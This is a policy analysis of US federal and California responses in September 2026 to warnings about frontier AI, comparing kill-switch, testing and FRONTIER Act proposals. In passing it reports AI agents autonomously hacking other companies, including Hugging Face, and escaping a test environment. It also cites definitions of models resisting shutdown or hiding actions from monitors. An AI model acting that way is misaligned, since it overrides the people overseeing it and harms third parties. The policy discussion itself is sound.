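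*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described the draft bill at 9:07 a.m. Washington time on 14 September, less than an hour before Trump's first post. Trump then spent the day rejecting new limits on AI while the Republican Senate leader was negotiating some.

But the talks were already in trouble. On 10 September, Gold reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (2026) that senators might introduce the bill as early as the following week. A day later, Gold reported in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (2026) that negotiators disagreed over how far it should go. Their public statements suggest part of the disagreement. Cruz wrote of catastrophic risks "involving biological or nuclear threats", while Klobuchar wanted developers to work with government experts to verify and test their models. A law limited to biological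 and nuclear threats would not cover AI agents that break into other companies' computers on their own, as OpenAI's models did in July.

Thune sounded more hopeful before the posts than after them. On the night of Saturday 12 September, hours after Amodei published his essay, he spoke with Klobuchar about a "path forward". He told the Associated Press that Congress could put guardrails around the more serious threats without harming America's ability to stay ahead. On Tuesday he still called the bill the "right approach", but wondered "if it gets any traction" with everything else going on. As majority leader, Thune largely decides what the Senate votes on, so he could have helped the bill advance, but he also needed Democratic votes to reach 60.

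Cruz said on Tuesday that his committee was "working hard" on a possible markup, where it would amend a bill and vote on whether to send it to the full Senate. "The question is, do we get bipartisan agreement?" he added. The talks had stalled by 29 September, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026).

### Hawley's investigation and his testing bill

Without waiting for those talks, Hawley opened an investigation into OpenAI in the week before Trump's posts over its system's attack on another AI company, the Associated Press reported. *Washington's AI paralysis* (Basu, 2026) described the investigation's subject more broadly as AI's "existential risk". A senator can start an inquiry without a floor vote or the president's signature, but needs a subpoena to force a company to hand over documents.

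He also had a bill with Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, that would require the Energy Department to set up a program to test advanced AI systems and evaluate the risk of serious incidents, including loss of human control. Cruz's description of the Thune–Klobuchar bill did not directly address loss of control. The Energy Department runs the national laboratories that design American nuclear weapons, so it has supercomputers and scientists who are used to handling dangerous secrets.

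Hawley told Roll Call that the bill extended what Trump was already doing. He thought the administration was doing some of this testing informally and said he was glad of it. He wanted to put "a little more process around it" so that it would continue. His point applies well to the voluntary framework, because a company can leave it and the next president can cancel it.

Hawley was blunter in a letter he and Blumenthal sent to congressional leaders asking for a vote. Solender (2026) published parts of it in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* on the evening of 15 September. The two senators wrote that recent hacks by swarms of AI agents had "removed lingering doubts" about the damage such agents could do. They added, "Industry-led evaluations are not enough." By signing the letter, Hawley rejected both the idea that the danger was a hoax and the self-policing that Johnson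 had recommended the same day.

Hawley's distrust of the companies goes back further. In the fall of 2025, he and the Democrat Dick Durbin introduced the AI LEAD Act, which would classify AI systems as products so that people could sue developers when the systems harm them. The libertarian magazine Reason said in *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) that the act would set the industry back. Johnson argued in September 2026 that product liability law already covered AI companies. Hawley evidently thought Congress still had to say so, and American courts have differed on whether software counts as a "product."

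### What happened to Kennedy's kill switch

Of these measures, only Kennedy's reached the Senate floor. His AI Emergency Button Act would require anyone who sells an advanced AI model in the United States to give it a kill switch. The company would hold the switch and decide when to use it, but the House bill from Lieu and Moran would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown. In his quoted remarks, Kennedy did not name an agency to check whether the switches worked.

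Passing a disputed bill in the Senate usually takes days and requires 60 votes to end debate. A senator can instead ask for unanimous consent to pass a bill immediately, and it passes without a recorded vote unless any senator objects. Senators mostly use this procedure for uncontroversial business, and a new mandate on the AI industry was clearly controversial.

Kennedy tried it because he saw no other way to act quickly. He told Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*, that an AI bill "would be impossible" before the midterms and probably in the lame-duck session too. He said he was unsure whether anyone would object.

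Kennedy made his request on the evening of Wednesday 16 September. According to Anadolu Agency's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026), he warned about recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system helps to build a better version of itself, which then does the same. He said that, in the worst case, a model could be beyond effective human control. Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, blocked the request by objecting. Paul proposed a bipartisan committee to study possible safeguards and the risks of superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than people. Kennedy refused because he thought another study could cause further delay.

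One senator objected to Kennedy's request for immediate passage of his bill, but a committee could still take it up. The Senate never voted on the bill, although Kennedy said in a press release carried by Targeted News Service that the Senate had blocked it. Without a vote, the episode does not show how many of his colleagues supported him.

Paul's best argument was about procedure. He told reporters on Thursday that regulating a whole industry in a single day on the Senate floor would be "crazy". Unanimous consent skips the hearings and amendments in which senators might find problems with a bill, and this bill had problems. A developer can shut down a model running on its own computers, but it may have no way to stop a copy that someone has stolen or legally downloaded. If the company controls the shutdown switch, a shutdown also depends on its willingness to cut off its own customers.

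Paul's argument about scope was weaker. He asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyzes prescriptions. Kennedy had said his bill applied to advanced models, so the answer depends on how the law defines "advanced", and Congress could set a threshold that excludes medical software.

Kennedy had good reason to be impatient with studies. In 2024, a Senate working group recommended that the country spend at least $32 billion over three years on AI development and safeguards, but the Associated Press noted that little came of it. The House task force's long report had not led to an AI safety law either.

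In *Rand Paul Blocks John Kennedy's AI 'Kill Switch' Bill*, published on the conservative site Townhall, Bolt (2026) wrote that Paul was right. Paul gave Trump the outcome he wanted, no new rule, but for different reasons. Someone who believes runaway AI is a hoax has no use for a committee on how to guard against it.

### Tillis and the doubters

Tillis rejected Trump's "hoax" framing on 15 September, but he wanted the industry to act before Congress did. He told Roll Call that the industry needed "a kind of Manhattan Project" to work out how to regulate itself. He said the companies should also decide what they would need to punish those who broke the rules, and that Congress could write some of the rules into law.

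Tillis's position went further than Johnson's "they can self-police", because Tillis wanted consequences for companies that misbehave and saw a role for legislation. It was closer to the supervised industry regulator that Amodei and Altman had supported in August. It had the same weakness as Johnson's plan to get the companies to agree first. Tillis would not face voters again, so it was easier for him to contradict Trump, and his colleagues had less reason to follow his example.

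John Barrasso of Wyoming and Rick Scott of Florida spoke more about the chances of AI legislation than about its merits. Barrasso, the Senate Republican whip, whose job includes counting votes, said on 15 September that discussions were continuing but that he did not see "a solution to the point that it's going to have a vote". He also mentioned the short calendar and other priorities. Scott was more pessimistic. In an Associated Press story published just after midnight that day, he listed things Congress had failed to do, including passing a budget, and asked, "So you think we're going to get AI done?"

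Neither man said that AI was safe or that rules would be wrong. But a whip who predicts that a bill will not get a vote gives his colleagues a reason not to work on it. Scott did support some AI rules. Fox News' *Voters address concerns surrounding artificial intelligence* reported that he had introduced a bill to give parents more control over their children's access to chatbots.

Mike Rogers, a Trump ally and the party's Senate nominee in the swing state of Michigan, came closest among Republicans to endorsing Amodei's main demand. He said Amodei's warning had convinced him that "we must slow down development" so that government could catch up. Basu reported this early on 14 September, so Rogers was responding to Amodei, not to the posts. He went further than Thune, Hawley or Kennedy, whose bills would test, restrict or switch off dangerous models without setting a slower pace for the whole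 industry.

In the House, Republican Russell Fry of South Carolina was founding a caucus for small AI businesses with Democrat Suhas Subramanyam. One of its aims was to start work on a federal framework for regulating AI, according to Solender. Including small companies in the discussion is a practical response to the worry about regulatory capture.

### Bannon and the populist case

On Tuesday 15 September, the day after the posts, Steve Bannon spoke in Washington on the same stage as Senator Bernie Sanders, the Vermont independent and democratic socialist. Bannon was a White House adviser in Trump's first term and remained a prominent voice on the populist right. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, organized the event, called the Pro-Human Assembly. In March the institute had issued 33 principles for what it calls a pro-human movement, including that humans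 must remain in charge of AI, according to NPR's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon to share a stage* (2026).

Bannon opposed the companies mostly because of their power. *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit* (Curi, 2026) reported a speech in which he said Americans were "not gonna be supplicants to the oligarchs anymore". On this view, a few very rich men are building something that will change everyone's life, and nobody voted for it. The complaint holds even if AI never escapes human control, because a system that works exactly as its owner intends can still leave everyone else dependent on the owner.

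Vance, like Bannon, distrusted the AI companies, but when they asked for regulation, he suspected a trick and became warier of it. Bannon wanted tougher restrictions whether or not the companies asked for them. Vance therefore had to explain Amodei's support for rules, which makes little difference to Bannon's argument.

Bannon and Sanders disagreed about China. Sanders called for Trump to negotiate a treaty with Xi Jinping to pause the development of advanced AI. Bannon wanted to "quarantine every aspect of the ecosystem of artificial intelligence" from the Chinese Communist Party, denying it American chips and preventing it from stealing American technology. A successful quarantine would weaken Johnson's argument that China would catch up if American companies stopped, because a bigger American lead would leave more time for safety rules. But the quarantine would have to stop smuggling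 as well as legal sales, and China can also make its own chips and train its own models.

Bannon aimed the remarks Curi quoted at the companies and Beijing, while Sanders called Trump's ignorance of AI "truly embarrassing". Republicans who wanted AI rules had avoided blaming Trump before. In March, Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee released a nearly 300-page draft bill, which she called the "Trump America AI Act", that would place a duty of care on AI developers, according to Roll Call (2026). The newsletter joebot.xyz's *The AMERICA Act* welcomed it as a plan to "bring tech bros to heel". Putting Trump's name on the bill let Blackburn criticize the technology companies without appearing to criticize the president they had supported.

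### Opposition to Trump, or work already under way?

These senators had begun most of their September work before the posts. Thune and Klobuchar had moved a similar bill on AI innovation and accountability through committee in the previous Congress, before Trump returned to office. Hawley and Blumenthal had introduced their testing bill about a year earlier. The timing of Kennedy's measure is less clear, but he had announced his plan to bring it to the floor by the time the Associated Press published its story just after midnight on 15 September, so he is unlikely to have designed it as a response to Trump.

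Republicans who had worked on AI legislation did not necessarily support rules on frontier models. In April, Cruz and Democrat Brian Schatz proposed the CHATBOT Act, which would make AI companies offer family accounts that let parents control how children use chatbots, according to Axios' *Congress ramps up bipartisan AI efforts* (2026). Scott's bill was also about children. Republicans could support both bills without accepting anything Amodei said about losing control of AI.

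Cruz had also spent much of the previous year trying to limit regulation. In 2025 he backed a provision in Trump's tax bill that would have kept states from regulating AI, and White House officials including David Sacks supported it. Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump’s Tax Bill* (2025) reported that the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1 on 1 July 2025. Tillis, who later rejected the "hoax" claim, cast the one vote to keep it, so he was not especially in favor of AI rules. The Thune–Klobuchar bill would override state laws on certain catastrophic risks, which would have given Cruz a narrower version of the provision he lost. That gave him a reason to negotiate even if he shared Trump's dislike of regulation.

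The Senate's 99–1 vote to remove the AI provision from Trump's tax bill is the best evidence that Republicans would defy the White House on AI. Most Republican governors had written to Congress opposing the provision. PBS reported that Sarah Huckabee Sanders, the governor of Arkansas and Trump's former press secretary, afterward called its removal a win for Republican governors and for Trump's bill. She could praise Trump while helping to defeat his advisers because the rest of the bill survived and he had not personally championed the AI provision.

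On 14 September 2026, Trump personally rejected new limits on AI, which made it much harder for Republicans to support them. A Republican who voted for Thune's bill would be creating powers that the president had said the country did not need. Basu noted that any meaningful regulation would also have to survive his veto. Thune, Cruz, Hawley and Kennedy all kept working on their measures in the days after Trump's posts, but Senate Republicans did not have to choose between Trump and an AI safety bill in a recorded vote that month.

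## What did Democrats in Congress demand?

On Wednesday 16 September, two days after Trump's posts, 107 House Democrats, about half of the party's members in the chamber, asked Johnson to cancel the seven-week recess and hold votes on AI safeguards. Sam Liccardo and George Whitesides of California organized the letter with Ted Lieu and Lori Trahan, who each had an AI safety bill waiting in committee. "The American people need action, not vacation," Liccardo said, as quoted in Stan (2026), *Action, not vacation*. Johnson refused, and the House went home early.

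The letter predates Trump's posts by at least three days. Solender obtained a copy on Friday 11 September, a day before Amodei published his essay, when only Liccardo and his three co-organizers had signed. That same week, current and former Anthropic researchers warned publicly that AI could kill off humanity within a decade. Some of the other 103 signers may have joined because of what Trump wrote.

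Liccardo's draft asked Congress to act but did not insist on a particular law. "Reasonable minds may disagree" about how to regulate AI, it read, but not about "the imperative for Congress to act". CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* (2026) published the passage on the morning of the posts. The draft named Lieu's and Trahan's bills as examples and allowed for "any other variants". Democrats who disagreed about the bills could therefore easily sign it, and Johnson had no specific bill to accept or reject.

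The draft ended with an imagined history book called "Why Congress Slept", "likely written by agentic AI". The title plays on *Why England Slept*, John F. Kennedy's book about why Britain was slow to rearm against Nazi Germany. Solender reported that members of both parties had proposed keeping the House at work that week, but all 107 signatories were Democrats.

Don Beyer of Virginia and Sara Jacobs of California joined Trahan and Lieu at a separate press conference that Wednesday. The four also wrote to the leaders of both parties, pressing Jeffries as well as Johnson. Beyer said many members of both parties wanted their leaders to deal with the issue seriously before Congress left.

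### Jeffries asks for a slowdown

Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, spoke on Sunday 13 September, before Trump's posts. According to ABC News' *House Democratic Leader Jeffries calls on lawmakers to 'act urgently' on AI* (2026), he called for "decisive action now" to slow the pace of development and said the chief executives had acknowledged the need to do so. His remarks followed warnings from Jacob Coxon, the former Anthropic researcher, and from the executives.

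Jeffries said AI would be a "high priority" at House Democrats' meeting on Tuesday 15 September. They met behind closed doors and apparently did not produce a legislative plan, since Roll Call reported early that evening that neither party had united behind one.

Jeffries became a little more specific after the posts. On Monday he cited Trahan's work as an example of what his party was doing on AI. On Thursday 17 September, as the House was leaving, he described the Hugging Face attack at an event with Katherine Clark, the Democratic whip, and Pete Aguilar, the caucus chair. Clark called AI "an American issue" rather than a Republican or Democratic one. Democrats had a practical reason to describe AI as bipartisan, since they could not pass anything without Republican votes.

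### What the FRONTIER Act would require

Trahan wrote the FRONTIER Act with Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and they introduced it in July with two more members from each party. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will help cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done at least one of these things:

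- given help, not publicly available, with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon;
- carried out a cyberattack, or an act such as murder or theft, without meaningful human oversight;
- evaded the control of its developer or user.

Amodei's scenario of AI agents taking over the internet would qualify. Mass unemployment would not, and neither would a fall in share prices.

The duties increase with a company's size. Any developer of a frontier model would have to publish a report on each new model by the time it released the model. It would also have to tell Commerce within 72 hours of having reason to believe that it had lost control of a model or that someone had stolen one. A developer that had spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years, and taken in more than $50 million in revenue, would also have to publish a safety framework explaining how it tests for catastrophic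 risks and decides whether to release a model. It would have to follow that framework and hire an outside auditor every year to check its compliance.

A company could pass that audit with a weak framework, as long as it followed it. The largest developers, those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would therefore also need a licensed "independent verification organization" to judge whether their precautions were good enough. The test is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This may be very hard to apply, because a verifier might have to weigh faster medical research against a small chance of a pandemic, and nobody has reliable figures for either.

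These thresholds deal with much of Vance's worry about regulatory capture, because an ordinary start-up would fall far below them. One flaw is that Commerce could raise them but not lower them. If better methods let developers train a dangerous model with less computing power, Congress would have to pass another law to cover it.

The bill would also give the commerce secretary an emergency power to suspend or restrict a model. Suppose a verifier concludes that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk:

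1. The verifier has 72 hours to refer the case to the secretary.
2. The secretary can issue a provisional order, which takes effect as soon as the company receives it and lasts up to 45 days.
3. The company has ten days to request a hearing, and the secretary has 30 days from the request to hold it and decide.
4. The secretary can then issue a final order for 90 days and renew it on the basis of new findings. The company can challenge a final order in federal court.

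An order could cover a model that the company uses only internally. This matters because the models that attacked Hugging Face were experimental and OpenAI had been testing them.

Another clause would bar any official, "including the President", from limiting a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk except through this procedure. If the administration wanted to ban another model on those grounds, as it had briefly banned one of Anthropic's, it would have to give written reasons, let the company respond and set an end date. A Democrat who doubted Amodei's warnings but distrusted Trump might support the bill for that clause alone.

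### What the AI Kill Switch Act would require

Lieu's bill with Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, is much shorter. On 6 August, Lieu was already pressing for a vote, telling CNBC, "We need to get this bill across the finish line this year," according to his office's *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (2026). His reason was that advanced models were already hacking other companies.

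The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) and the FRONTIER Act would give emergency powers to different departments and on different grounds.

| | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations | Developed with computing power worth more than $100 million |
| Companies covered | Any developer of such a model, with more duties for larger ones | Those earning at least $500 million a year from the technology |
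| Who can order a shutdown | Commerce | Homeland Security |
| Grounds for an order | An imminent catastrophic risk | An incident that has already happened |
| Maximum fine for defying an order | $10 million a day | $20 million a day |
| When companies' main duties begin | A year or more after enactment | Under rules due within 90 days |

The "kill switch" in Lieu's bill is a range of controls. A company would need to be able to stop a model from running, cut off all its users, or suspend one suspicious account. When writing the rules, Homeland Security would also have to consider milder steps, such as slowing the model down or moving customers to an earlier version, which would help a hospital that depended on the model. A company ordered to act would have to preserve the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it works, so a shutdown would not destroy it.

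Homeland Security could give an order only after determining that an incident "has occurred", but the incident need not have hurt anyone. Ten deaths or $100 million in economic damage from a model's unintended conduct would count, and so would a model resisting shutdown or hiding its actions from a monitoring system. The definition also covers a model pursuing any goal its developer or operator did not intend, which, read literally, could include quite trivial misbehavior. The main protection against misuse is that any order must be proportionate.

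In a dispute over the July attack, the bill's wording would probably have favored Homeland Security over OpenAI. The bill excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing", and OpenAI could have argued that its models were being tested. But the bill defines red-teaming as something done in a controlled environment, which the models had left.

A company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours and go to a federal appeals court within 60 days, but asking for reconsideration would not pause the order. The fines are large but not ruinous for the biggest firms. For a company with $50 billion in annual revenue, or about $137 million a day, the maximum fine would cost roughly 15% of revenue for as long as it did not comply. Homeland Security could also refer the case to the attorney general, who could ask a court to intervene.

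### Sanders and the case for a pause

Bernie Sanders, who caucuses with Senate Democrats, wanted much more than either bill offers. In August he wrote to Altman, Amodei and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, telling them to pause AI development. The Next Web reported that he based the demand on the companies' published safety commitments and cited a petition signed by more than 1,100 AI lab employees. He also arranged an AI briefing for senators on 16 September, the day after he called for a treaty with China.

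Sanders's letters had no legal force, but he was shrewd to appeal to the companies' own promises. A company that has publicly promised to hold back under certain conditions can't easily object when a senator asks whether those conditions have been met. The FRONTIER Act would make such promises legally binding by requiring large developers to comply with the frameworks they publish, but it would not require them to promise a pause.

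A pause would also face the argument about China that Johnson used against a moratorium. Sanders's answer was the treaty, which would bind both countries. But a treaty would require China's agreement, a way to check that both sides comply, and Trump's willingness to negotiate it. A pause by American companies alone could start sooner but would be harder to defend.

Other Democrats were at least as concerned about jobs. On 7 August, Greg Casar of Texas introduced a bill with Jacobs and Valerie Foushee of North Carolina to protect workers from mass unemployment caused by AI. He had also suggested a tax on AI companies. On 10 August, he led a letter asking Johnson for open hearings with the companies' chief executives. The signatories cited threats to both safety and millions of jobs, according to Office of Rep. Greg Casar's *Casar Leads Call For Congressional Hearings With AI CEOs* (2026).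 Neither Lieu's bill nor Trahan's deals with job losses.

### Should federal rules replace state laws?

Democrats disagreed mainly over pre-emption, or whether it was worth overriding state AI laws to get a federal framework. Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026) explained in July that, with no such framework in place, AI was subject to state laws and to statutes written for other purposes.

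Trahan and Obernolte had first proposed a much larger bill, the Great American AI Act. Their 269-page discussion draft, released on 4 June, would have overridden some state laws. Lieu, Foushee and Josh Gottheimer of New Jersey rejected it the same day. They chaired the House Commission on AI and the Innovation Economy, which Jeffries had created for House Democrats, and wrote in its *House AI Commission Joint Statement on Proposed Discussion Draft on AI* (2026) that the draft "does not meet the enormity of the moment". Jeffries cited Trahan's work in September, three months after his commission had opposed her draft. Lieu had also joined Trahan in organizing a letter that recommended her revised bill.

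That revision was the FRONTIER Act. Its July text would stop states from imposing new obligations on AI developers about disclosing catastrophic risks, undergoing outside audits, or reporting safety incidents. States could still protect children, enforce consumer and civil rights laws against businesses that use AI, and set rules for their own agencies. They could apparently also require a kill switch, since the restrictions don't cover shutdowns. Roll Call described the override of state law as lasting three years, but the July text has no expiry date.

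Even some supporters of the bill objected to its timing. The override of state laws would take effect without delay, while large developers would have at least a year to publish their frameworks. A California law passed in 2025 already requires large developers to do this. If the override applied to that law, Californians could lose the state requirement months before the federal one began. It is unclear whether it would apply, because the bill bars only "new substantive obligations", and a court would have to decide whether a law already in force is new. One supporter quoted by Capitol Releases asked Congress to leave state laws alone "until their federal replacements are ready". That seems an easy change to make, and the bill's sponsors would give up little by making it.

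*FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objects to the override and to the lack of any way for whistleblowers to report violations. The bill lets the public report safety incidents confidentially. But a company can break the rules without causing an incident, for instance by misleading its auditor, and its employees are the people most likely to know about it.

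Maria Cantwell of Washington, the top Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, opposed overriding state laws if the federal standard was too weak. She was not part of the Thune–Klobuchar talks, though she had given feedback. In a floor speech on 15 September, the day after the posts, she told colleagues to stop "saying the industry can do what it wants". She asked for strong federal standards with "independent testing and real safeguards for the American people". Her position leaves room for a deal with a strong enough standard, and it mattered because Senate Republicans needed Democratic votes.

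The FRONTIER Act would do part of what Cantwell wanted. Its verifiers would need a federal license and would have to show their independence from the industry. But each company would choose its own verifier, presumably from firms that hope to be hired again. The bill also has no government testing program like the one in Hawley and Blumenthal's bill.

Trahan defended her bill at the Pro-Human Assembly on 15 September. She said it should "just be the start", and that it would put AI safety in the Commerce Department "out in the open where the public can see it", not inside the national security apparatus. That is partly an argument against relying on Homeland Security, as Lieu's bill does. However, her bill would not require Commerce to publish provisional emergency orders, only final ones with redactions.

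Neither remark, as Roll Call reported them, addresses the complaint about state laws. The best answer is probably that a bill leaving every state law in place would have given the White House and Republicans such as Cruz little reason to negotiate, because they had long wanted to limit state regulation. Even so, the White House was reluctant. In June, Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) described it as skeptical of any approach that set strict requirements for companies.

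Democrats' best reason to refuse was that Trump's appointees would run the new system. An official chosen by the commerce secretary would set the minimum standard for safety frameworks and decide which verifiers got a license. Trump had called the danger a hoax, so his administration might set that standard very low, and states could not then demand more in the same areas. State attorneys general could sue companies that broke the federal rules, but that would help little if the rules were weak.

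### Did Democrats have a plan?

On the evening of 13 September, the conservative site American Almanac accused Jeffries of demanding action without a plan. In *Jeffries demands Congress rush to regulate AI*, Benson (2026) noted that Jeffries had named no bill on television and had promised only a caucus discussion, and wrote, "A meeting about a meeting is not a plan." The charge came from a commentator, not a Republican official, but it resembles Johnson's claim two days later that nobody in the room knew what a law should look like.

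Benson's description of the interview is fair, since ABC's report mentions no bill either. But Benson also argued that if AI were truly a priority for Democrats, the public would have seen draft language by then. In fact, both House bills had been public since July, with definitions, fines and deadlines, and Trahan's earlier draft had been public since June. Lieu and Obernolte had introduced another bill in April that combined more than 20 bipartisan proposals on AI, including better standards and evaluation.

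Benson added that Democrats had held seats on every relevant committee for years. As the minority, however, they could not set the committees' agendas. The FRONTIER Act was still before the House Energy and Commerce Committee, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act*, and the committee's Republican majority decided when it would take up a bill. Trahan said the proposals were ready and needed only "the willpower to move them forward", Stan reported.

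A fairer criticism is that Democrats had several plans and had not chosen one. Lieu's and Trahan's bills would give shutdown powers to different departments, Cantwell wanted stronger standards before she would give up state laws, and Sanders wanted to stop development altogether. Some disagreement is normal before a bill reaches the floor, and Congress could pass both House bills if it settled who would be in charge in an emergency. But 107 signatures are just under half of the 218 normally needed to force a House vote against the Speaker's wishes. Even a bill backed by every House Democrat would have needed a few Republicans to reach 218.

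The charge is most accurate about Jeffries's own request to slow AI development. Neither House bill would do that. The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Department suspend a particular model in an emergency, and the AI Kill Switch Act would let Homeland Security shut one down after an incident. A company that filed its reports, passed its audits and avoided such events could keep developing AI at any speed.

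## How did Democratic governors and candidates respond, and did voters care?

Democrats in Congress could not pass a law without Republican votes, but Democratic governors could act on their own. On Thursday 17 September 2026, three days after Trump's posts, Governor Josh Shapiro of Pennsylvania gave a speech asking Washington to regulate AI. The next day, Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed an executive order on AI safety, N-9-26. Both men were likely candidates for president in 2028. *Potential Democratic candidates race to respond to AI threat amid Trump's dismissals* (Colvin, 2026), an Associated Press report, described would-be candidates as rushing to show that they took the warnings about AI seriously.

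### What Newsom's order changed

Newsom ordered state officials to put two recent laws into effect faster and to recommend further changes to state law by 16 November. The order placed no new requirements on AI companies.

Newsom had signed both laws on 9 September, as CIO Dive reported, before Amodei's essay and Trump's posts. Senate Bill 813 sets up a system for certifying outside organizations that can assess AI models. Assembly Bill 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors, with standards for their independence. These laws should help California build a supply of qualified auditors, but he still needed advice on how to make AI companies use those auditors.

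Colvin wrote that the law Newsom was speeding up calls for kill switches. That overstates it. Officials only had to study the idea, and the order did not require AI models to have one, according to Ruskin (2026), in *Newsom Orders Formation of State AI Panel to Study 'Kill Switch' Options*. The local news site MyNewsLA listed the proposals under study in *Newsom Expands AI Oversight, Advances 'Kill Switch'* (2026):

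- an emergency shutoff for frontier models, perhaps with an independent organization checking regularly that it works;
- auditors stationed inside frontier AI companies;
- independent checks of the safety frameworks and risk assessments that companies file;
- a wider definition of the safety incidents that companies must report, to include loss of control.

Auditors inside the companies might make the most difference. The models that attacked Hugging Face were experimental, so anyone who inspected only finished products would have missed them. The proposal on incidents suggests that California's existing reporting law did not clearly cover such an attack.

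Newsom had rejected some of these ideas in 2024, when he vetoed a bill that would have required a kill switch. He objected that it singled out the largest and most expensive models regardless of how people used them. *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (Kuang, 2026) attributed his "change of tune" to growing public alarm. The hacks had given him both new evidence and a political reason to change his position, and it is hard to tell how much each influenced him.

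The order was mainly a response to those hacks and to the industry's warnings. Newsom's announcement highlighted the Hugging Face attack (Wright, 2026, *Newsom signs executive order to consider AI regulation*). But he also used the order to criticize Trump, saying that Washington was abdicating its responsibility to protect Americans. On 23 September, when he named four experts to advise the state, he criticized Trump again, accusing him of offering "superficial solutions" to complex problems (Governor of California, 2026, *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order*).

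### What the state's experts recommended

The four experts included Alondra Nelson, who ran the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy under President Biden, and Rob Reich, a Stanford professor who had advised the federal AI Safety Institute. The resulting recommendations went much further than the order. California published them on 18 November, two days after the deadline.

Developers of large AI systems would have to show that they could shut down their models. If a company refused to contain a dangerous system, state officials could order an immediate shutdown. This addresses the main weakness of Senator Kennedy's bill, which would leave the company in control of the shutdown switch.

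Companies would have 48 hours to report a critical safety incident instead of 15 days, according to Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026). The 15-day limit is long given that AI agents are breaking into other companies' computers. California would also extend its whistleblower protections to contractors and former employees.

In the California report, the experts also suggest that the state consider assigning auditors to companies, whereas Trahan's FRONTIER Act would let each company choose its own verifier. Rif Saurous, who works for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had told a state Senate hearing in October that auditors were "under soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the labs.

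The most ambitious recommendation in Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) was a power to cap recursive self-improvement, the process Kennedy had warned about in the Senate. That process was also one of Amodei's reasons for wanting a slowdown, so a cap would come closer to his request than either House bill. The cap would be hard to write into law because engineers already use AI to help write code, and the law would have to specify how much help is too much. The experts also wanted companies to disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development, which would at least give the state something to measure.

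None of this was law when Newsom published it. California legislators could not propose new bills until they returned on 7 December, and Newsom was due to leave office in January. On 17 September he had raised the possibility of a special session on AI, but two months later AVERI, a nonprofit that works on AI auditing, was still urging him to call one.

Much therefore depends on Xavier Becerra, the Democrat elected in November to succeed Newsom. He promised to move quickly with the legislature on "full incident reporting and real shutdown authority". He also said AI companies "do not get to grade their own safety", as Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) reported. Those remarks commit him to the shutdown power but not to the cap.

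In the week of the recommendations, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI under existing law, seeking to hold it liable for cyberattacks that its AI agents had carried out. A win would give some support to Speaker Johnson's argument that existing law already covers AI companies. But a lawsuit comes after the damage, and the experts wanted the state to be able to step in sooner.

### What Shapiro announced

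At an AI summit in Pittsburgh on 17 September, Shapiro called for new federal rules that would require independent oversight and more transparency, and "prioritize safety above all else". He also wanted the United States to push China for "practical guardrails" (Koscinski and Potter, 2026, *Shapiro calls on Trump to regulate artificial intelligence development*).

Shapiro was less gloomy than some other Democrats. He said he did not think it "inevitable" that AI would take over the world or that someone would "misuse it to kill us", as long as the country had tough regulations, KYW Newsradio's *Gov. Shapiro calls for AI safeguards that 'prioritize safety above all else'* (2026) reported. He directly disagreed with Trump, who had called the same danger a hoax that week. But Trump's posts were not the reason for Shapiro's position. WPXI's *'I do have real concerns'* (2026) reported that he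 was renewing his calls for federal regulation.

Colvin said the speech outlined the steps Shapiro was taking in Pennsylvania, but the only state step she reported was an executive order he had already signed. The order sets rules for how the state government uses generative AI. It may prevent an agency from relying on a chatbot's mistakes, but it does not limit the companies that build frontier models.

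In August, a month before the posts, Shapiro had also discussed restrictions on data centers, complaining in CBS News' *Shapiro on placing guardrails on AI data centers in Pennsylvania* (2026) of developers "trying to bulldoze our community". Local limits can protect residents from noise or higher bills, but they do little about a dangerous model, which a company can train in another state.

### What a state cannot do

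Both governors acknowledged that they needed the federal government. Newsom said on his podcast on the day he signed the order that "California will do what it can" and that the federal government had to do its job. Shapiro said the problem would require national "and, in fact, international, leadership and collaboration".

California has unusual influence over AI for a state because OpenAI and Anthropic are based there. It can fine and audit them, and perhaps order them to shut down a model. It has no such power over a laboratory in China, and the US Constitution bars states from making treaties. A state shutdown order would also not affect copies of a model that someone had already taken abroad.

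Congress could also override state rules, which neither governor conceded in their reported remarks that week. Newsom had been fighting federal pre-emption for months. When Trump signed an order in December 2025 that sought to pre-empt state AI laws, Newsom accused Trump and David Sacks of "running a con" (Governor of California, *Trump's AI executive order advances corruption, not innovation*, 2025). Unlike an act of Congress, an executive order generally cannot cancel a state law by itself.

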